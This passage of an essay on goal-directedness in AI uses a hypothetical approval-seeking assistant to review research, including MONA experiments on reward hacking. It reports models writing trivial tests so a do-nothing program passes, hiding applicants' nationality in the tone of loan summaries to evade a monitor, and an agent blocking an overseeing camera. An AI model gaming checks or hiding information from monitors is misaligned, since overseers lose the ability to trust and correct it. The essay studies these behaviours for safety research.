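So Arthur is an agent by this test, and its utility is the rating of its action. This is our own analysis, but Kenton and colleagues analyse a very similar system. In actor-critic learning, a critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. They conclude that the actor responds to changes in the world only if they change the critic's estimates. They count the actor and the critic as two agents with different utilities, since the critic's aim is to make accurate estimates.

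Arthur resembles the actor, and Hugh resembles the critic, except that Hugh rates actions by his own values instead of predicting a reward. Together, Hugh and Arthur behave like a single agent that cares about consequences, as the last row of the table suggests. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that we can accurately describe the actor and critic as one agent that tries to influence the world.

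In a private communication in 2019, Christiano pointed out that one apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system doesn't show the actor as an agent. Anyone who relied on that diagram would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. We could make the same mistake with Arthur if we noticed that it doesn't care about consequences but forgot that Hugh does.

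The test also helps tell whether an agent is trying to influence the person who judges it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content. Some researchers had proposed that it choose content by the clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, rather than by real clicks, so that it would have no reason to change those opinions. But designers often build such models from records of past clicks. In that case, if people became easier to sway, the records would change, which would change the model and then the recommendations. The system would be adapting to how its content influences people, which under this test is the sign that it is trying to influence them.

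We could test Arthur's flattering notes in the same way. If Arthur learns that the notes have less effect on Hugh's mood and sends fewer of them as a result, its choices depend on how the notes influence him.

Whether an approval-directed system counts as an agent depends on what we include in the system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that only the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because these would change their behaviour only with more training. An Arthur that predicts Hugh's ratings afresh each time is an agent by itself, but if Arthur is a trained network that no longer responds to changes in what Hugh thinks, the agent is Arthur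 together with its training process.

The choice of variables matters here as well, and the same mouse can count as an agent in one diagram but not in another. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model omits an agent's true utility, the test will misidentify the causes of that utility as the utility itself. Suppose we record what Arthur books and how each journey turns out, but leave out Hugh's ratings. When journeys change, Hugh revises his ratings and Arthur books something else, so Arthur seems to care about journeys. When a human and a robot have the same utility, as in an assistance game, the procedure treats them as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error. MacDermott and colleagues add that the test requires some variables to represent how the others work, without defining which ones.

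### Is the answer up to the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measure only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Much of its criticism concerns MEG.

Some of their examples involve goals that behaviour can't reveal. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random does as well as any strategy for finding it. We then learn little from the mouse's score of 0, because a hungry mouse would get the same score. This objection seems right, but it isn't a serious problem for MEG, because MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that a low score may only mean a lack of evidence.

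Their point about how finely we describe goals is more important for Arthur. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time, and many matches won't show which. They ask whether a mouse that wants cheese wants this particular piece, or wants it now, and whether owning the cheese would be enough. Similarly, if Arthur has only written honest reports, MEG would give it the same score whether we take its goal to concern the number in Hugh's file, Hugh's later opinion or his present considered judgement.

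Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MEG treats a system as the only decision-maker. They imagine two mice that move at the same time, each trying to allow for what the other will do. Calculating the best behaviour for both quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Hugh and Arthur could have a similar problem. Arthur predicts how Hugh will rate a plan, but Hugh's rating depends on why he thinks Arthur proposed it. If Hugh suspects that Arthur chose a plan to impress him, he may rate it lower, and Arthur has to allow for that. The calculation of Arthur's 1 bit avoided this problem by treating Hugh's ratings as fixed.

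Looking inside a system may not help. One method trains a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity, using example networks that the method's designers already consider either more or less goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this method also struggles to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it.

Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is probably too strong. An observer has to choose a target, but the score for that target doesn't depend on the observer. Anyone who asks how well Hugh's ratings predict Arthur in the four situations should get 1 bit, and anyone who asks about journeys should get 0.19 bits. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right if the question is whether Arthur is goal-directed, with no target specified, because the measures can't answer that.

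### How hard do language models try?

Researchers have also begun to measure goal-directedness in language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is, so their score compares what it achieved with what it could have achieved:

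GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance.

They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, but every measurement had a random error of around 10%. Measuring a 10-centimetre block once typically gives an error of about a centimetre, but averaging 25 measurements reduces this to about 2 millimetres.

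The researchers first asked each model to find the height of a block. They used its errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully while building. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, then build them while the environment randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and sometimes interrupted with passages from Wikipedia.

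Most models weren't fully goal-directed. Every one of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better, but still not as well as it could have. The order of the models stayed roughly the same from task to task, which is some evidence that the score measures a lasting feature of each model. But the evidence comes from one kind of environment and from models that companies have since replaced. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

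The goals in these tests came from the user's prompt. Everitt and colleagues say they measured only how strongly a model pursues the goal it is given, not any goals it may have acquired in training, such as keeping its answers short. So a goal set by someone else counts, and the score doesn't depend on whether we would call it the model's own. Shah, a co-author, had wanted to distinguish agents that pursue other people's goals, but this definition applies to them in the same way as to any other agent.

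We can use the formula to score Arthur's purchase of the flexible ticket, assuming that both agents could choose any of the three options. A random choice among them would, on average, cost £133 and get a rating of 0.71.

| | Score for keeping the cost down | Score for Hugh's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur, which buys the flexible ticket | −1.25 | 1 |
| Cost-minimising agent, which buys the cheap ticket | 1 | 0.45 |

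If somebody had told Arthur to keep the cost down and scored it on that alone, it would have seemed less goal-directed than an agent that chose by flipping a coin, even though it made full use of its abilities to do what Hugh would approve of. Everitt and colleagues recognise that a high score isn't always desirable, since many ethical principles limit what we may do in pursuit of a goal. Their example is that it is good to make money, but not by fraud. Arthur's refusal to invent a death in the family would lower its score for cost in the same way.

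More recently, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined tests of behaviour with evidence about what happens inside a model. The researchers alter an agent's environment or give it several goals. They also try to read its beliefs about its surroundings, and its plans for the next few steps, from its internal activity. They can then check whether its actions make sense given what it seems to believe. An agent that walks into a wall may be wrong about where the wall is, rather than have a weak goal. A similar method could show whether Arthur bought a bad ticket because it mispredicted Hugh's judgement or because it wasn't following that judgement.

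*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (ICLR 2026) proposes using interventions to tell whether a system only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. Arthur could give a mixed result. Suppose we changed its record of what Hugh wants, so that it started looking for flights to the wrong city. If Arthur checked Hugh's messages again, it would soon correct the record, which looks like a mechanism for keeping a goal stable, although the correct destination would have come from Hugh. If we instead changed the rule that tells Arthur to consult Hugh, nothing in its design would necessarily restore the rule.

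## Should goal-directedness be defined by the dangerous behaviour it is meant to predict?

We can measure how well a target predicts Arthur's behaviour, but we still have to choose the target. We could avoid the choice by asking whether Arthur does the things that made people afraid of goal-directed agents. Shah suggested this when he doubted that "goal-directed" was the right term. He wrote that the property he had in mind might be "thing that pursues the standard convergent instrumental subgoals".

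The claim that most goals lead to these subgoals is called the instrumental convergence thesis, a name Bostrom (2012) gave it in *The Superintelligent Will*. Shah suggests using this expected effect of having a goal as the test for having one. *AGI safety from first principles* similarly uses "goal-directed agency" for a set of traits that includes pursuing instrumental goals even when this leads to extreme outcomes, and it adds that AGI (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) might not have these traits.

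### Starting from intuitions or from the danger

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, at first planned to study goal-directedness in two ways. He would start with intuitions about what a goal is and try to make them precise, and he would also work backward from the arguments that AI is dangerous to find which property they depend on. He expected the two approaches to converge, but he gradually lost interest in the second.

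Shimi had tried working backward from Omohundro's essay about AI drives, which argues that a goal-directed system will improve itself. The only feature of goal-directedness he found in that argument was that such a system does things that clearly make it better at reaching its goal. The argument that the system will become more rational relied on the same feature, and so, as far as he knew, did every other argument about AI risk that mentions goals. This was just the ordinary idea of trying to reach a goal, which he was already studying directly. So he preferred to write a definition, test it against philosophical intuitions, and only then test it against the arguments about risk.

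This shows less than Shimi thought, because he examined the arguments as written. Those arguments assume from the start that an agent has a goal, so it isn't surprising that he found a goal among the premises. He might have found something different if he had started with the feared behaviour, such as a machine disabling its off switch, and asked what could cause it.

A commenter replied that the two approaches aren't very distinct. If Shimi relied only on intuitions about human goals, he would probably miss important ideas, and if he also used intuitions about superintelligent machines, he would already be thinking about the danger. The commenter also doubted that there was one fundamental property to find, any more than there is for tables or democracy, and thought it would be better to treat goal-directedness as a loose cluster of traits and work out which are useful to include. Shimi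 gave up the distinction, which he said had "felt shakier by the day". He still thought there was a core concept, close to human goal-directedness, that researchers could adapt to different purposes.

Someone else worried that requiring a definition to match our intuitions might rule out one that works perfectly well for the arguments about risk. Shimi agreed that such a definition would be fine. Most people would call pleasing Hugh a goal, so Arthur is goal-directed if the definition must match intuition. If intuitions are only a starting point, we have to find out what Arthur does.

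In a related discussion, a participant told Shimi to find another name for what he was studying if he wasn't trying to capture most of what people call goal-directedness. The participant thought the main reason to study the subject was that humans have goals, since otherwise we couldn't ask whether an AI system does what humans want. Shah's suggestion does badly by this standard. A woman who puts the kettle on has the goal of getting a cup of tea, whether or not she is also trying to gain influence. His phrase would work better as a description of a separate property than as a definition of "goal-directed".

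### The circle, and a way out of it

If seeking power is part of what "goal-directed" means, then "goal-directed agents seek power" is true by definition and explains nothing. Similarly, knowing that poisonous mushrooms make people ill doesn't help a mushroom picker judge the one in her hand. She needs a sign that she can check before she eats it. Designers likewise want to know, before they have to switch a system off, whether it will resist.

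*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power would help with many different goals from the further claim that superintelligent agents will actually pursue whatever is useful in this way. Shah's definition makes only the second claim trivial, and only for agents already called goal-directed. It doesn't settle whether money, for example, helps with most goals. But an argument for danger requires that agents actually pursue power, so anyone who adopts the definition has to show separately that the systems people build will fit it.

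We could start with the behaviour we fear, look for the feature of an agent that produces it, and use "goal-directed" as a name for that feature. The definition would not be circular, because it would refer to the feature rather than the behaviour. Doctors first knew cholera by its symptoms. Once they had identified the bacterium, they could define the infection by that instead. The link between the infection and severe diarrhoea was then a discovery rather than part of the definition, and doctors could also discover that many infected people never fall ill.

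The commenter who answered Shimi had roughly this kind of plan. Dangerous AI systems would probably share some ways of thinking, such as making long-term plans and pursuing convergent instrumental goals. Researchers could look for the traits that make a system much more dangerous but only a little more capable, then design training that prevents them. Shimi thought nobody yet understood the traits well enough to design such training.

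Naming the cause also helps when different causes produce the same behaviour. *AGI safety from first principles* points out that evolution gave people a drive for power itself, which makes it hard to tell how much of our influence-seeking comes from reasoning about what power is good for. Someone who wants power for its own sake isn't pursuing it as an *instrumental* subgoal, so Shah's phrase, taken literally, excludes them. Yet they may be more dangerous than someone who wants power only until a project is finished.

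### Does Arthur seek power?

Arthur will seek power if Hugh approves. If Hugh wants his company to grow and would approve of buying a competitor, Arthur will pursue influence by buying it. If Hugh is worried about power cuts and would like Arthur to keep a backup of itself, Arthur will pursue survival by making one. An imitation learner trained on Hugh's finances will pursue resources by saving a fifth of its income if Hugh does.

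We can expect fewer of these subgoals because Arthur pursues none of them for itself. One of Shah's readers asked whether the assistant would take on the human's instrumental subgoals but no extra ones of its own. An agent with its own long-term goal would want a backup whether or not Hugh was worried about power cuts, and would want it most if he was thinking of switching the agent off. In that case, Arthur would delete the backup if Hugh preferred that.

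So whether Arthur fits Shah's phrase depends on Hugh. If Hugh were a monk who had renounced wealth, the same program would give his money away. We could count only the subgoals that an agent pursues without anyone's approval, which most people worried about losing control of AI would probably prefer. But then we have to ask again whose goal it is, as Shah did with his example of an assistant that switches from X to Y. The narrower definition also doesn't help Hugh's rivals, since Arthur buys up the competitor either way.

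Training might produce extra subgoals that nobody approved of. In the discussion where Shah described his assistant, commenters considered whether a system trained in separate episodes would care about anything after the current one. One argued that training would select against a system that spent an episode making money for later, because it would earn no reward during that episode. Another thought that a system might learn to care about something because it brings reward, without learning to stop caring when the episode ends. This is hard to settle by argument, but researchers have tested something close to it.

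### Training on approval one step at a time

The test uses MONA, the training method that Lindner explained in his interview with Filan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025, with Shah as senior author) presents the method as a way to prevent reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The paper concentrates on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

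In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises:

*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of all later rewards

In MONA, it favours the action that maximises:

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for the action, and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent is trained to look only one step ahead, and any further foresight comes from the overseer. The overseer can think for as long as necessary but mustn't base the approval on what actually happens after the action.

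Farquhar and colleagues say that Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents has a similar target, which they formalised so that they could test it. But Arthur predicts a rating each time it acts, whereas a MONA agent receives ratings in training and might not predict them afterwards.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed an earlier approach to the same problem, decoupled approval, in 2020. Their agent asks for feedback on an action chosen separately from the one it carries out, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't get the credit. This resembles Christiano's comparison of two ratings given in the same mood. Farquhar and colleagues regard decoupled approval as similar to MONA, but say it needed stronger assumptions.

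They also proved a result about incentives, using diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is optimising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward, while in MONA they run only through the current situation and that step's two rewards. This is about as close as anyone has come to proving that an approval-trained agent lacks convergent instrumental subgoals, since money and influence are useful mainly in later situations. But the agent still has an incentive to make a rater think well of its current action, so within a single step it is trained to treat approval as an outcome.

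### Three places to cheat

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way was cheating. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the specified reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

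Filan asked why MONA would prevent this, since an easy test can be as correct as a hard one. Lindner answered that ordinary training pushes the model towards easy tests because they lead to more reward in the second step, and MONA removes that incentive. But he thought the main reason was probably that the grading model also tended to favour thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. So this result depends partly on the overseer already favouring roughly the right behaviour.

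In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

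The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than that, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it wrote that the debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing the applicants' nationalities without changing the right answers greatly reduced this model's score, which shows that it was using nationality. The change made little difference to the MONA model, whose score was about the best possible without knowing anyone's nationality.

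The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to disabling an overseer. An agent on a grid of sixteen squares gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should get only one point. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. It loses 0.01 points per step and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so a second box is always worth the extra time.

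Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a version with a small neural network:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The researchers calculated the approval here from an agent that already behaved perfectly, and Hugh usually couldn't offer approval that good. But in another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. The approval therefore did more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

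### The short horizon and the approval

MONA changes two things at once, the horizon and the source of foresight, so we need to know what each contributes. Farquhar and colleagues varied them separately in some of the experiments:

| Training looks ahead | Approval comes from | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of the episode | A forecast of how useful the step is | To cheat, in all three experiments |
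| One step | Nobody | Too little to do the task (Camera Dropbox) |
| One step | A forecast of how useful the step is | The intended behaviour, in all three experiments |
| One step | Letting another model finish the task and scoring the result | To cheat (loans) |

The first three rows suggest that the short horizon prevents cheating and approval makes the agent competent. But in Camera Dropbox, very noisy approval was even worse at preventing cheating than no approval.

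But the last row doesn't fit. There, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the resulting score as approval. The agent still looked only one step ahead, yet it learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to use nationality. It didn't need to plan, because the approval already reflected the consequences of its summary. A short horizon therefore isn't enough to prevent this behaviour if approval depends on what happens next.

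An overseer who only forecasts the consequences can cause a milder version of this problem. Filan pointed out that overseers may be safe if they know very little or a great deal. Say Arthur proposes a new subsidiary that would make its money by bribing officials. Hugh has no special reason to approve if he can't see that it would be profitable, and he will object if he sees how it would make its profits. He wrongly approves if he foresees the profits but not the bribes. Lindner thought this middle state was less likely than either extreme, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. In the loan experiment, for example, traders might notice the hint about nationality and bet on a high score, and an overseer who relied on their prices would approve of the summary without knowing why it worked.

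Heath's own experiments replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with approval learned from examples. The approval for an action was one classifier's estimate of the chance that it belonged to the intended behaviour, minus another's estimate of the chance that it belonged to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This is very weak evidence about safety, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole can't cheat much either. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath, an independent researcher, acknowledges these limitations. Longer training could produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

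### What caution costs

A MONA agent will usually earn less of the measured reward than an ordinarily trained one. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which an overseer might not have approved because expert players at first took it for a mistake. MONA can still do better than copying people. If approval measures how well an expert would do after each possible action, a MONA agent that optimises perfectly earns at least as much as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues meant the method for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, for which they thought it was probably unnecessary because people could still notice and fix the systems' mistakes.

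Filan, who follows computer Go, wasn't sure that Move 37 was a good example, because Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he returned to the board and the commentators began to see its point. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and seeing how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected that approval could take an agent well beyond human ability, because he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. An experiment like Filan's would be much better evidence than one famous move of how much ability an agent loses by relying on approval.

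### What the experiments can't decide

These experiments show that the way a system receives approval can make a large difference to whether it learns to cheat. They are weaker evidence about whether it would seek survival, money or influence. Blocking a camera helps the agent on the grid in the way that disabling an overseer would, but the agent has no concept of an overseer. The language models had only two steps to plan in. MONA also removes only a reward for long-term scheming, so a system that acquired a long-term goal some other way might still scheme.

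More data of this kind wouldn't settle what to call the agents. People who disagree about whether the MONA agent has the goal of getting approval or no goal at all can still agree that it blocked the camera 0% of the time, and about what it would do if the approval changed.

The experiments can still help anyone who wants to define goal-directedness by its cause. A short horizon seemed likely to be what separates Arthur from the agents people fear, but the model with the fixed decision-maker cheated despite its short horizon. It cheated because its score depended on the actual consequences of its action, including those that no overseer had foreseen. If we use "goal-directed" for agents with scores of that kind, Arthur doesn't count as goal-directed when Hugh rates a plan by thinking about where it might lead. Arthur does count if Hugh instead runs the plan in a perfect simulator and rates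 it by the profit at the end, and Arthur then has a reason to choose a plan that makes its profits by bribery.
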